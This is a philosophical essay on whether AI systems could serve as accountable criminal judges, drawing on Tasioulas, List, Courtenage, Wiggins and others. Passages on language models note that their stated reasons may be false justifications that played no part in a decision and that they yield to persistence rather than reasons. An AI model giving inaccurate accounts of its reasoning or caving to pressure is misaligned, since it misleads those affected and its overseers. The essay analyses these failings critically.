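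Greco insists that the responsible person be human because he thinks a judge can credibly take responsibility for a sentence only if she shares the vulnerability of the person she sentences. Like that person, she must know that life is short and that nobody gets back years spent in prison. He argues that something people can back up like a hard drive has no reason to fear for its existence. This part of his argument has more to do with solidarity than with accountability, since a judge could understand what prison does to people without explaining her sentences, and the reverse is also possible.

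He extends his objection to machines that assist judges. Like Vos, he doubts that judges will go on checking them, and he fears that robot assistants will bring in robot judges by stealth. Florio reports that he thinks a court that disposes of 280 cases with one click is doing administration, not justice. A judge who read all 280 files would be in a different position, even if a machine had drafted every judgment.

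### Four worries about machine explanations

Tasioulas thinks that the reasons in a judgment help the person who receives it to understand the decision and to challenge it if it is unlawful. They also give that person some assurance that the judge considered their arguments, and that the decision matches the law because the judge applied the law, not by coincidence. Tasioulas has four worries about whether deep-learning systems, which find patterns in data through many layers of calculation, could give such reasons, and resolving one would leave the next in place.

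There may be no explanation to give, or none that anyone will disclose. A company may keep its method secret, as Northpointe did with COMPAS, or a government may worry that people who know the method will game it. With some systems, even the designers can't say why a particular result came out. Tasioulas cites the legal scholar Emily Berman's point that more powerful algorithms are likely to be more opaque, so a court might have to give up some accuracy to get an explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), a 2016 investigation showed that American judges who used risk scores in sentencing did not fully understand how the software calculated them, so they could not have given offenders a complete explanation of the sentences they received.

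A person affected by a decision may be unable to understand the explanation for it. Volokh accepts that a machine judge might be able to report only that it had applied certain mathematical transformations to certain values. A full printout of these calculations would be accurate but useless to the burglar. Most defendants also find legal language difficult, but a lawyer can usually put it into ordinary words. Nobody can do that with the printout unless the calculations correspond to something ordinary words describe.

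Even an explanation that the burglar can follow may state what caused the decision without justifying it. Tasioulas gives the example of a system that told photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by whether there was snow in the picture. Anyone can understand that explanation, but snow doesn't justify calling an animal a wolf, even if the system were nearly always right because people tended to photograph wolves in snow.

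Legal predictions can have the same defect. Lex Machina apparently predicts the outcomes of American patent cases better than patent lawyers do. It uses data about more than 100,000 past cases, including the names of the judges and law firms and the value of the claims. A litigant who lost because of his law firm's name would have an explanation, but he would also have a serious grievance. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) argues in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* that even if a system that learns from legal texts accurately predicted what a good judge would decide, its prediction would come from correlations between such things as patterns of syntax.

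Finally, a machine may produce a good justification that played no part in the decision. Volokh specifies that an AI judge should give reasons *supporting* its decision, not explain why it reached that decision. Tasioulas calls this kind of justification fool's gold. In some cases, one system makes the decision and another then writes the explanation. The burglar could still use such a justification, since he could understand it and his lawyer could attack it on appeal. But he would have no assurance that his arguments had affected the decision.

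One design that Volokh considers is harder to classify. The machine writes the most persuasive opinion it can for each possible outcome, scores the opinions for persuasiveness, and picks the outcome whose opinion scores highest. The arguments do influence the decision, but they do so because they are likely to persuade the reader, and an argument can persuade people without being sound.

Tasioulas first presented this material in a lecture in October 2021, about a year before the release of ChatGPT, and language models have since changed which of the worries matter most. A model can write a page of plain English about why 18 months is appropriate, mentioning the burglar's record and his remorse. If the reasons are good, they are intelligible and they justify the sentence, but it remains uncertain whether the remorse affected its length. Engineers could investigate by running the same file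 again without the remorse and seeing whether the sentence gets longer. Nobody can perform that experiment on a judge who has already decided the case. A longer sentence would show that the remorse made a difference, but not that the machine had treated it as a reason for leniency.

### How far human judges answer for their decisions

Human judges do not always live up to this ideal either. In England and the United States, someone who loses a case generally can't sue the judge for damages, even if the decision was badly wrong. This immunity is largely meant to protect judges from intimidation by litigants. It removes liability but not answerability, since the judge still has to give reasons and a higher court can examine them. The immunity therefore undermines the popular argument that machines shouldn't judge people because nobody could sue them, but not Tasioulas's argument.

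Juries are a more serious difficulty. In an English or American criminal trial, jurors deliberate in secret and normally announce their verdict without giving reasons. Yet Tasioulas favours juries as a way for ordinary citizens to take part in judging. He might say that the jurors still own their verdict, because twelve people heard the evidence and committed themselves to a conclusion. But this reply separates owning a decision from explaining it, and suggests that owning it is sometimes enough. A machine's inability to explain its decisions would then matter less than much of the literature implies, and its inability to own them would matter more.

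Judges do not always write their own reasons. Volokh mentions that American appeal courts route some simple cases to staff attorneys, who draft a decision for a panel of judges. A review on Jotwell cites the principle from *Morgan v. United States* that the one who hears must be the one who decides. It is hard to reconcile that principle with a judge approving a pile of these drafts unread.

The reasons judges do write may be inaccurate. Volokh thinks that people often can't say with any confidence why they believed a witness or used their discretion in a particular way. They have a reaction and then offer an explanation they hope will persuade. He cites research by Andrew Wistrich and colleagues, who found that judges' emotional reactions to litigants often materially influence their decisions, even in ways the law would not authorise. Very few judges would write in an opinion that they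 had disliked the defendant. So human judges, too, can give a good justification that played little part in their decision.

The philosopher John Zerilli and others have therefore accused critics of opaque algorithms of a double standard, because they demand a transparency from machines that they don't demand from people. Greco opposes robot judges but largely agrees about explanation. He concludes that the objections to black boxes that give no reasons, or insincere ones, either can be overcome by engineers or apply even more strongly to human beings. His main objection is that the machine's black box is "not only opaque, but empty".

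Tasioulas replies that the kind of explanation behind a decision matters, as well as whether anyone can find it. Even if a judge reports her private thinking about the burglar badly, it probably included his record and his remorse. This is a good reply if the alternative resembles the snow classifier, but it does not help when the judge's real reason was dislike. He also suggests that people can interpret one another because they share a human nature. They can, up to a point, but the same familiarity may make a judge's false explanation easier to believe.

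His remaining reply is that human judges can at least live up to the ideal, so it is reasonable to hope that they will. That hope alone would be little comfort to a man whose own judge had not tried to meet it. But giving reasons can improve a judge's behaviour even when the reasons don't accurately describe her thinking. Suppose she tells the burglar that he got 18 months because of his record, and his lawyer finds that last week she gave 14 months to a man with a worse one. She now has to explain the difference, whether or not the record was what really moved her, and she will have to be more careful with the next burglar. A court could also hold a machine to its published reasons by adjusting it whenever its sentences departed from them. But unless the machine can recognise that it owes the burglar consistency with what it told him, the court and its engineers would be doing that part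 of the judge's job.

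## Whether a machine could be accountable

Whether a machine could recognise that it owes the burglar an explanation depends on what accountability requires, and philosophers who think machines can't be accountable assume quite different requirements. Their conclusion is easy to accept for a tool like COMPAS, which produces a score and can't reply. It is more contentious for language models, which can discuss a decision for as long as the person affected wants. Much of the philosophical work was written before language models existed.

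### The capacities that accountability needs

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most accounts of moral responsibility agree that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she helped to cause it, could consider what her action might lead to, and chose that action freely. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, Christian List proposes similar conditions that can apply to companies and machines as well as people. The agent must be able to make moral judgements about its choices and act on them, must have the information needed to make those judgements, and must control which option it takes. Critics of machine judges often add that the agent must be able to commit itself and revise its own aims, or that it must have something to lose.

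Control matters because nobody can reasonably ask you to justify something you couldn't have avoided. A machine that sentences the burglar to 18 months could lawfully have given 14 or 22, and would have given a longer sentence for a worse record. Current systems have this modest kind of control, but so does a thermostat. Most philosophers also require that the choice come from the agent's own values, and it is much less clear that a machine has values of its own.

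An accountable agent must also understand what is at stake. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, requires it to know what will follow from its action and to recognise that result as a harm. We excuse young children because they lack this understanding. A language model can describe accurately how four extra months in prison might affect a man's job, tenancy and children. That may be enough for List, who requires only that an agent have the relevant information or reasonable access to it.

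Other writers think more is required. Carissa Véliz argues that computers are "moral zombies", which act like moral agents but are not moral agents because they lack sentience. Bernd Stahl thinks that understanding a moral statement requires sharing the form of life that gives it meaning. In *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI* (2016), Jenkins and Purves call it plausible that robots will lack mental capacities that human moral decisions depend on, such as empathy. In 2019 Tasioulas wrote that AI systems could not "as yet" understand in any meaningful sense what their symbols stand for. Language models have made that claim harder to assess. They connect the word "prison" with the right things, which is a large part of how we tell that other people understand the word, but they learned those connections from what people have written. There is no agreed test for whether this amounts to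 understanding.

Responsiveness to moral reasons is the capacity most directly connected to answerability. Pettit argues in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation* that conversable agents are fit for responsibility. Roughly, an agent is conversable if other people can challenge its conduct with reasons and it can give reasons in reply. A dog is not conversable in this sense, because even if you can stop it from barking, you can't persuade it that barking is inconsiderate.

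In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) criticised Delphi, an early model trained to imitate people's moral judgements about short descriptions of situations. Delphi's output for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "It's bad", which confuses a health risk with a moral wrong. Their deeper objection is that ethics develops through debate, including dissent from widely accepted norms, so an average of existing judgements can't replace it. They also argue that Delphi lacks agency and so can't be responsible for its verdicts.

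Newer language models can discuss a judgement after making it. They can consider an objection, accept part of it and revise what they said. But they also tend to agree with whoever is pressing them, and a system that abandons a correct judgement because the user has repeated himself is responding to pressure rather than to reasons. Current systems therefore respond to reasons to some extent, but not reliably.

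For Tasioulas, the rational autonomy that lets a judge commit herself to a decision matters most. His 2019 article emphasises deliberation about what one's ultimate goals ought to be, and he thinks no existing or realistically foreseeable machine comes anywhere near it. This matters in sentencing because a judge who appeals to deterrence may have to defend deterrence itself, and she might later decide that she has been giving it too much weight. A language model can write a good essay on whether courts should aim at deterrence or desert, but its training and the ministry's instructions determine which it pursues in court. A judge also works towards aims set by a legislature, but she took the job voluntarily and can criticise those aims in her judgments or resign.

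Tasioulas leaves open the possibility that machines could one day have this capacity. If they came close to it, he thinks, there would be a case for giving them a moral status comparable to ours, with rights as well as responsibilities. This would be awkward for a government that wants accountable machine judges, because a machine that could answer for its sentences as a person does might also be one that the government could not simply own, copy and switch off.

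Robert Sparrow gives a reason to require that an accountable agent have something to lose. He argues that a machine can't suffer, so nobody can punish it, and therefore we can't hold it responsible. (Greco's related point about vulnerability concerns what judge and defendant share.) Courtenage replies that there is nothing it is like for a company to suffer a punishment, yet we punish companies. But a company at least has money and a licence to operate, and people who care about keeping them. The ministry would lose a good deal if its sentencing system were shut down, but there is little reason to think that the system would lose anything. Having something to lose is probably the capacity that current machines most clearly lack.

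Facing consequences may be the part of accountability that matters least to the objection, because answerability doesn't depend on it. A judge on her last day before retirement has almost nothing to fear from an appeal, but she can still sincerely explain to a burglar why she sentenced him to 18 months.

### Acting for the right reasons

*Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, 2015) makes two objections to autonomous weapons that apply equally to machine judges. One is that no list of rules can capture moral judgement, so machines can't reproduce it. This is a good objection to a program made of rules, but a learning system doesn't need anyone to write the rules down. A language model can usually tell a friendly joke from a cruel one, although nobody has produced a satisfactory rule for doing so. Purves and colleagues would presumably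 answer that imitating the results of moral judgement is not the same as exercising it.

Their other objection is that a machine would not make its decisions for the right reasons. They argue that this would be objectionable in at least one respect even if its decisions matched or improved on those of a good person in every case.

Suppose a judge gives the burglar 18 months because 18 is her lucky number. The sentence is within the lawful range, and a conscientious colleague would have chosen the same one. The burglar still has a complaint, because his sentence has nothing to do with him. If she had chosen 18 months because she disliked his accent, he would have a worse complaint, since she would also have treated him with contempt. A machine has no contempt for him, so his complaint against it can't be as serious. It also treats him somewhat differently from the superstitious judge, because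 the sentence it gives depends on his record and his remorse.

According to Purves and colleagues, though, the defendant's remorse would not be the machine's reason for leniency. Whether they are right depends on what acting for a reason involves. List's account of agency requires only states that represent how things are, states that set goals, and the capacity to act on both. A sentencing system might meet those conditions, and remorse could then be its reason in much the same way that rising costs are a firm's reason for raising prices. On a more demanding view, the system would act for that reason only if it saw the remorse as justifying leniency.

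No sentence imposed by a perfect machine could show which description was correct, because its sentences would be the same either way. The sentences imposed by real machines can provide some evidence. If the burglar's lawyer turns out to have written his apology, a judge who cares about remorse will give it less weight, but a system that has only learned that apologies go with shorter sentences may reduce the sentence anyway. The system could also learn about coached apologies, but each such improvement makes it harder to say what it is still missing.

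### The argument from manipulation

Courtenage thinks machines fail the control condition because people decided what the machines value. He imagines that X wants Z to suffer and secretly limits Y to actions that harm Z. Y can still be responsible, since Y may have wanted to harm Z anyway. But suppose X instead tampers with Y's mind so that Y can't conceive of doing anything else. Y still acts on Y's own desires, but is not responsible for the action because X put those desires there. The philosopher Robert Kane calls this "covert nonconstraining control", in which the controller gets his way by giving people the desires he wants them to have, without forcing them.

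According to Courtenage, every machine is in the position of someone whose mind another person has altered. People build machines to achieve their own goals, and they can be confident that a machine will do so only if its design determines what it aims at and how it chooses. The machine therefore always has an excuse for what it does. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argue similarly that engineering and programming undermine the autonomy a robot would need in order to be accountable.

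Courtenage considers several ways in which a machine might avoid the objection. A random element could make it possible for the machine to have chosen differently, but its designers would have put that element there, whereas a person who rolls a die has decided to let the roll determine the choice. A machine that can rewrite its own code doesn't avoid the objection either, because it would evaluate the changes by standards that came from its original design.

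This last point seems to apply to people too. When a woman reconsiders the values she grew up with, she has to use other values, many of which also came from her parents and teachers. List makes this comparison, pointing out that parents help make us who we are but can't normally answer for what we do as adults. Courtenage accepts that influence by others is a matter of degree, and that a machine with a sufficiently weak design might be responsible. His example is a robot whose only instructions are to make people happy by being happy itself and to learn how. He doesn't say how weak a design would have to be.

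A language model is hard to place on this scale. Its developers first train it on an enormous amount of human writing, and it picks up assumptions and values that mostly nobody selected individually, which is a bit like growing up in a culture. They then train it further to behave as they want, and a court that used it would add its own instructions. These later stages look much more like what Courtenage describes.

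The manipulation argument is also hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody chose a learning system's sentence of 18 months. In Kane's cases, a manipulator wanted the result, and we can blame him. The designers of a sentencing system never wanted this burglar to get 18 months rather than 14. A defender of machine judges could therefore say that if the designers fixed the sentence, the burglar should ask them about it, and if they didn't, they didn't manipulate the machine into it. But showing that nobody manipulated the machine wouldn't show that it is responsible, just as a storm isn't responsible merely because nobody manipulates it. The machine would still need the other capacities.

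### Agency without a mind

In 2004 Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed a way to avoid these questions. On their view, a machine is a moral agent if we can usefully describe it as interactive, autonomous and adaptive. Roughly, this means that it responds to its surroundings, can act without outside prompting, and can change the rules it acts on. It doesn't need a mind or free will. They compare machines with dogs, which can save lives in search and rescue or damage furniture, and which owners correct without thinking them morally responsible. Floridi and Sanders say we can likewise hold machines accountable but not responsible, and modify or delete those that behave badly.

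This kind of accountability involves much less than a judge's. Suppose the machine gives the burglar 22 months because it mistakenly counted another man's conviction. The engineers correct the system and the court reduces his sentence. That is a good outcome, and it didn't require finding anyone to blame. But the machine has not explained or justified anything to him. Tasioulas could accept everything Floridi and Sanders say about correcting machines and still think nobody has answered for the decision. Deborah Johnson also worries that treating computers as moral agents will distract us from the people who make and use them.

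Some philosophers think that a machine could qualify for more than this. John Sullins suggests that a robot would be a full moral agent if it could carry out a nurse's duties autonomously and understood its responsibilities within the healthcare system. Daniel Dennett required higher-order thoughts, such as beliefs about one's own beliefs, and named HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as a fictional machine that would qualify. His condition makes sense for answerability, because a judge who reconsiders a sentence is thinking about her own earlier judgement. A language model can write that its earlier answer was too harsh, but establishing that it has a belief about an earlier belief is much harder.

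The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues on practical grounds that military robots should be able to interpret human blame and respond appropriately, since they will sometimes make mistakes in telling combatants from civilians. If blaming a robot made it more careful, blame would serve one of the purposes it serves among people, but not the others. A man whose brother the robot killed probably wants it to be more accurate next time, but he also wants somebody to understand what happened to his brother.

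### What corporations show

The best-known argument for machine responsibility is that we already hold some non-human agents responsible. We blame, boycott and fine companies without supposing that they have experiences. List (2016), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, argues tentatively that group agents lack consciousness. If companies can be responsible without being conscious, a machine's lack of consciousness doesn't rule out its being responsible.

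List takes corporate responsibility literally. Well-organised companies can judge what is permissible and act on the judgement, often through compliance departments and ethics committees, and outsiders can challenge them with reasons. He discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but nobody bore as much legal responsibility as seemed appropriate. Theorists like List would treat the company itself as responsible. In *Group Responsibility* (2019) he argues that a group's responsibility cannot be reduced to that of its members.

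Voting can produce a group decision that differs from the members' views. Suppose three appeal judges may increase the burglar's sentence only if an old conviction is really his and recent enough to count.

| | Is the conviction his? | Is it recent enough? | Should the sentence increase? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

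If the court votes on the two questions and then applies the rule, it increases the sentence, although two of the three judges think it shouldn't. List and Pettit have shown formally that a group can't in general keep its views consistent by adopting the majority's view on every question. In this case the increase seems to belong to the court more than to any of its members.

List thinks that machines could be responsible in the same way. Agency needs some mechanism that gathers information, sets goals and acts on them, and in his view that mechanism could in principle consist of neurons, circuits or committees. He even suggests that a group agent is a kind of artificial intelligence whose hardware is social.

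But if the burglar asks the three judges why his sentence went up, Judge B can tell him why she thinks the conviction is his, and Judge C can tell him why he thinks it is recent enough. Only Judge A supports the result, but each step has a judge who believes it and can defend it. Similarly, a customer who complains about a company's decision usually reaches a person eventually, who may be unhelpful but can understand the complaint. When a machine decides, nobody inside it can defend the steps or understand a complaint.

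Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, argue that this difference makes the analogy useless. They imagine a racist programmer who builds a system for approving mortgages and later gives up his racism. The system goes on making the same racist decisions because it acts without him. If everyone at a racist bank had a similar change of heart, the bank would change as well, because a company is made up of people and acts through them. The staff would start getting rid of the racist policies.

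Bhargava and Velasquez think that comparing machines to companies makes machine responsibility harder to defend than it needs to be, because a company has an excuse that a machine lacks. If its members decide to do wrong, the company can't refuse, like someone whose brain an evil neuroscientist has altered. Anyone who wants to defend machine responsibility, which Bhargava and Velasquez don't rule out, would do better to argue for it directly.

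Courtenage uses almost the same image but reaches the opposite conclusion. He sees the machine as a victim of manipulation, but not the company, because its members have free will and can change its goals. The conclusions differ because Bhargava and Velasquez ask who controls the machine when it acts, while Courtenage asks where its standards came from. No programmer is controlling the machine when it settles on 18 months, but its standards came from its designers. Courtenage's question seems closer to what the burglar wants to know, since a judge would not explain much about her sentence by saying that nobody had interfered with her on the day.

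List is aware that companies may be conversable only because their members are. He replies that what matters is whether the company as a whole responds to reasons, and that a machine could do this by some other mechanism. That is possible, but companies are no evidence for it, since we have never encountered a responsible company with no people in it. The analogy therefore shows that an agent can be responsible without being conscious as a whole, but not that responsibility can exist where nobody is conscious. The philosopher Stephanie Collins thinks that it can't. She accepts that collectives can be responsible, provided that some of their human members are aware that what the collective does is wrong.

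List would let autonomous systems make high-stakes decisions only if they, or at least their legal representatives, are fit for responsibility. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to him, objects that requiring machines to be moral asks too much of current technology when there are other ways to check a system's quality. It adds that transferring liability to someone else needs a separate justification.

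### Language models that give reasons

When List wrote about conversable machines, he said he wasn't claiming that any existed. It is now easy to imagine the burglar's lawyer arguing with one. She tells a language model that it has counted another man's conviction against her client. It checks the file, agrees, and reduces the sentence from 22 months to 18. She then argues for 14 because he is sorry, and it replies that it has already given him credit for his remorse and explains why it won't go lower. A judge might have said much the same. If conversability only means being able to take part in an exchange like this, language models have a good claim to it.

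The model's explanation of the sentence may be false. Engineers could test the explanation's account of remorse by rerunning the file without the remorse, but this wouldn't show whether the explanation omits something else. To check for omissions, they could add something that ought to make no difference, such as a note that the prosecutor expects 22 months. If the sentence rises and the explanation doesn't mention the note, the explanation has omitted something that affected the sentence.

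Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, so the engineers can run a further test by deleting or altering a passage and letting the model continue from there. If the model arrives at 18 months with or without the paragraph about remorse, that paragraph probably played little part in the decision. Language models can fail both kinds of test. Their explanations can also pass and still be misleading, because the engineers will only find the influences they think to look for. And if developers reward a model for explanations that people like, its explanations may become more convincing without becoming more accurate.

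Judges misreport their reasons too, and nobody can run these tests on a judge. But if the tests do show why the burglar received his sentence, he learns the reason from the engineers. The model's own account is just more evidence for them to check.

Even if the explanation is accurate, the model may be responding to the lawyer's persistence rather than her reasons. She could test this by pressing a good objection and a bad one equally hard. If the model gives way both times, it has not really judged either objection, but a model that never gives way is no better, since it would have kept the other man's conviction in the calculation.

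Commitment is harder to test, because it depends on what happens after the conversation. A judge who tells the burglar that remorse counts will normally remember this when another remorseful burglar comes before her the following week. By default, a model starts the next case with no record of the last one. A court could fix this by storing every ruling and supplying the relevant ones each time. The model might then be more consistent than any judge, which would benefit the burglar. It would be natural to say that the court had committed itself to treating remorse consistently and was using the model to keep that commitment.

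Now suppose the ministry decides overnight that remorse should no longer count. A judge who had to apply the new rule could still tell yesterday's burglar why she gave him credit for being sorry, and could add that she thinks the change is a mistake. A language model might say the same if its training made this likely. But the ministry could probably get it to defend the new rule instead by adding a line to its instructions.

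## Human solidarity, reciprocity and mercy

Premise 2 of the objection implies that the burglar would lose something if a machine sentenced him, even if it kept its commitments and explained them truthfully, because it would not share in human solidarity with him. This is the vaguest part of the argument. Most people associate "solidarity" with trade unions, and a judge is not supposed to be on the defendant's side.

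### Wiggins on shared human nature

Tasioulas takes the idea from the Oxford philosopher David Wiggins. In a passage that the 2019 article quotes, Wiggins gives three reasons why a shared human nature matters. It lets us understand one another, because we interpret each other through common sensibilities. It is a precondition of the solidarity that leads us to condemn treating a human being "as a mere thing or a mere tool". It also fits our picture of ourselves as beings who choose our own ends, rather than existing for a set purpose as a kettle does.

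All of this can come up in a sentencing hearing. A judge may realise that a burglar is mumbling his apology out of shame and not indifference. She may refuse to add six months to his sentence just to frighten other burglars. She may talk to him as someone who could decide to live differently.

She may also do none of these things. Wiggins writes of human solidarity "(where present)", so he evidently doesn't think shared human nature guarantees it. Premise 2 is therefore most plausible as a claim about what a human judge can offer and a machine can't.

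Wiggins (2008), in *Solidarity and the Root of the Ethical*, illustrates solidarity with an example from the French Revolution. The writer Chateaubriand described the members of the National Convention as tender family men who wept at children's games and, with deep compassion, had their neighbours beheaded for the greater happiness of the human race. Wiggins thinks they lacked solidarity rather than benevolence, because people whose benevolence is unrestrained will sacrifice one person whenever this makes enough others happier. He explains solidarity using Philippa Foot's suggestion that in some sense "no one is to come out against one of his fellow men".

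Wiggins traces this restraint to a response that comes before any reasoning. Simone Weil observed that we step aside for a passer-by differently from how we step aside to avoid a billboard. We recognise the passer-by as someone who will try to make sense of us while we try to make sense of them, and who may consent or refuse.

### Empathy, impartiality and loyalty

A judge can have solidarity with the burglar in this sense without feeling empathy. She might find him repellent and still see that she may not use him merely as a warning to others. Empathy can even mislead her. In *Empathy and Ethics*, a 2025–26 Royal Institute of Philosophy lecture, Rowan Williams argues that it is a "risky half-truth" to call empathy the key to ethics, partly because we may reduce another person's strange experience to something we can cope with. Tasioulas describes the typical human decision-maker as able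 to "understand and empathise with our plight". His argument would be safer without the appeal to empathy, because many competent judges don't empathise with the people they sentence.

Impartiality isn't the same as solidarity either. The revolutionaries could say they had counted everyone's happiness equally, including that of the people they executed. A machine that set sentences to minimise the total harm from burglary would be impartial in the same way. It would give this man 24 months if that deterred enough other burglars, and it would do the same to anyone else in his position. The ministry could prevent this by forbidding sentences longer than the offender deserves. The machine would then treat him as solidarity requires, but only because somebody had programmed the limit.

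Solidarity also differs from group loyalty. Wiggins rejects the word "fraternity" because brothers owe each other special consideration, which nobody can give to everyone. A judge owes solidarity to both the burglar and the family whose house he broke into, so it can't require her to take sides. *The Solidum in Solidarity* compares Wiggins with Jürgen Habermas, who also extends solidarity to morality as a whole rather than confining it to a class or a political cause. But Habermas's solidarity requires people to promote one another's welfare, whereas Wiggins starts from what nobody may do to anybody. Wiggins's version is easier to ask of a judge, who can't be expected to make the burglar better off by sentencing him.

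### Reciprocity between official and citizen

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller held that laws should meet eight requirements, such as being public, clear and possible to obey. One is that officials must follow the law they have announced. Fuller called departures from these requirements "an affront to man's dignity as a responsible agent". Tasioulas develops this into an account of reciprocity. The burglar could find out what the law forbade and plan his life around it, and the judge commits herself to applying that law to him. Both use their reason to follow the same standards and are answerable to them.

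Tasioulas illustrates this with two kinds of doctor in Plato's *Laws*. The slave doctor rushes from patient to patient, prescribes by trial and error, and explains nothing. The free doctor discusses the illness with the patient, learns from him, and gets his consent before prescribing. A trial should resemble the free doctor's consultation, with the burglar making his case and the judge giving reasons that show him she has considered it.

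Both of Plato's doctors are human, though, and a judge who hears forty guilty pleas in a morning may be more like the slave doctor. Tasioulas concedes that reciprocity may lose its value completely if the law is grossly unjust or if officials' decisions systematically depart from it. A burglar judged by a human who ignores the law probably gets less of what Fuller wanted than one judged by a machine that reliably follows it, because the second burglar could at least have relied on what the law said.

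### Judges who could be defendants

*Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2019) argues that people who judge others should be liable to face judgement themselves, a condition it calls role-reversibility. This encourages a judge to think "there but for the grace of god", and it makes judging a form of self-rule, since citizens are judging one another. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think role-reversibility is among the best reasons for keeping criminal juries, and that the law will be ready for robot judges once robots are also defendants.

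Putting robots on trial might not be enough, since a machine with nothing to lose in prison still couldn't fear the burglar's sentence for itself. The jury example is also limited, because juries normally decide guilt and leave the sentence to a judge, so the burglar's neighbours would have no say in whether he gets 14 months or 18.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility serves further ends that a democracy with AI judges might achieve in other ways. One is presumably to discourage harshness, because people are less likely to support cruel sentences they might have to serve. If so, it may be enough that the machine could one day sentence the minister who introduced it and the legislators who set the sentencing range. This reply works well if role-reversibility is valuable only for its effects.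 It works less well if a burglar wants the person deciding his case to think about being in his position, since the minister will never hear of him.

### Bearing the weight of a decision

*Bearing the Moral Weight* (Susienka, 2026) gives another account of what a human adds, based on Stephen Darwall's idea of recognition respect, which people deserve as human moral agents, whatever they have achieved. Susienka argues that when a decision could change someone's life, this respect requires the decision to be made and communicated by a person who appreciates what is at stake. That person bears the decision's moral weight. A judge who sends a man to prison for life, for example, should feel the seriousness of doing so. If nobody bears that weight, something is missing even when the decision is correct.

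Susienka also objects to being judged by her postcode or by what her parents did. She says she deserves "a judgment about my case, not a report about people like me". This complaint is fair against a risk score, but less fair against a language model that has read the burglar's whole file and can discuss it in detail. Her point about moral weight would apply to both.

She includes doctors among the people who should bear this weight, whereas Tasioulas is content to let a machine diagnose cancer. The two views can be reconciled, because a doctor can take a machine's diagnosis, think about what it means for her patient, and sit with him while she explains it. A judge can't so easily do the same with a machine's sentence, because a sentence is something one person does to another rather than a finding. Susienka says that a person who passes on an AI's conclusion must also endorse it as her own,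 so the judge in version (b) would have to make up her own mind about the 18 months.

Susienka thinks people who hand over such decisions also damage their own dignity, because they stop exercising moral judgement and taking responsibility for their society. A judge who has to apply a harsh law to one defendant after another may start to question whether it is right. The argument is plausible, but someone who cares only about results could accept it too, since having fewer people question bad laws is a bad result.

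### Public condemnation

*Justice by Algorithm*, an article about criminal sentencing, compares two imaginary judges. Judge Judy works out each sentence herself. Judge Joe always imposes the sentence recommended by ProTRACTOR, a program as good at sentencing as Judy is. The article argues that Joe's sentences fail to condemn anyone, because he hasn't formed a view of any of the crimes.

This matters if a criminal sentence is supposed to express something. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that punishment differs from a parking fine because it expresses disapproval, often on behalf of a whole community. Punishing a burglar can show the victims that other people take their rights seriously. Robert Nozick added that a punishment's severity is a way of telling the offender "this is how wrong what you did was".

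Perhaps Joe could condemn the burglary in a speech and let ProTRACTOR set the length of the sentence. A stern speech followed by a very light sentence would be confusing, which supports Nozick. But when any sentence from 12 to 24 months is reasonable, hardly anybody will hear more disapproval in 18 months than in 17. If Joe had read the file and meant what he said, his speech might achieve most of what Feinberg wanted.

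*Justice by Algorithm* proposes a principle of "meaningful public control", which requires somebody with the standing to act for the political community to be responsible for each sentence. In principle, that could be a public official who designs the program rather than a judge who chooses every sentence. A private company acting on its own commercial preferences lacks this standing. The condemnation argument, like the earlier point about who chose the 18 months, counts much more against learning systems than against a published table of sentences.

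### Mercy for a repentant burglar

A judge gives a repentant burglar 12 months, the shortest sentence the law allows, and a machine gives 12 months to a man whose case is identical. Tasioulas thinks the judge has given her burglar something extra, because by choosing a lenient sentence when a harsher one was also reasonable, she expresses her own values and character. He compares this kind of mercy to a gift from one person to another, perhaps one she makes in the hope that the man has genuinely repented.

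Offenders are entitled to many reductions in sentence. If the guidelines take four months off for remorse, a judge who forgets to deduct them from the burglar's sentence has made a mistake. Tasioulas points out that legal rules can contain mercy of this sort, and a machine can apply them. His example needs leniency that goes beyond the rules. Suppose that after every discount the judge could still reasonably choose anything from 12 to 16 months. The burglar couldn't complain about 16, but the judge chooses 12 because she wants to give him a chance.

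It is difficult to build a machine that does this. If its developers made it choose at random between 12 and 16, a burglar who got 12 would just have been lucky. If they made it give 12 to everyone who showed certain signs of repentance, leniency would become another rule, and anybody who showed those signs could demand it. The judge does something in between, because she has reasons for choosing 12 but they don't oblige her to. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, conclude that nobody could automate mercy, even in principle. They also think that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, presumably because it helps a judge imagine needing mercy herself.

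"Even in principle" may be too strong. A language model could write that both 12 and 16 months are defensible and that it has chosen 12 to give the man a chance. But current models probably can't trust him. If he burgles another house a month after his release, he will have let the judge down and may be ashamed to face her again, whereas the machine will only have been wrong about him. This is a real difference between the judge's sentence and the machine's, although it is smaller if the judge sees so many burglars that she has forgotten him.

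The ministry could also be merciful through the machine. A ruler who declares an amnesty shows mercy to prisoners he has never heard of, even if a computer prints the release papers. Similarly, a ministry that set its machine to favour short sentences would be showing mercy to burglars in general, but it wouldn't be responding to a particular burglar's repentance.

### Doubts about mercy in court

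Some philosophers think that judges shouldn't give this kind of gift. Tasioulas reports that Kant considered mercy to offenders the highest injustice, except in narrow cases of crimes against the sovereign, and that Bentham and Hegel also had doubts. Kant's exception suggests he was worried that a judge who pardons a burglar seems to give up somebody else's claim, whereas a sovereign who pardons an offence against himself gives up only his own.

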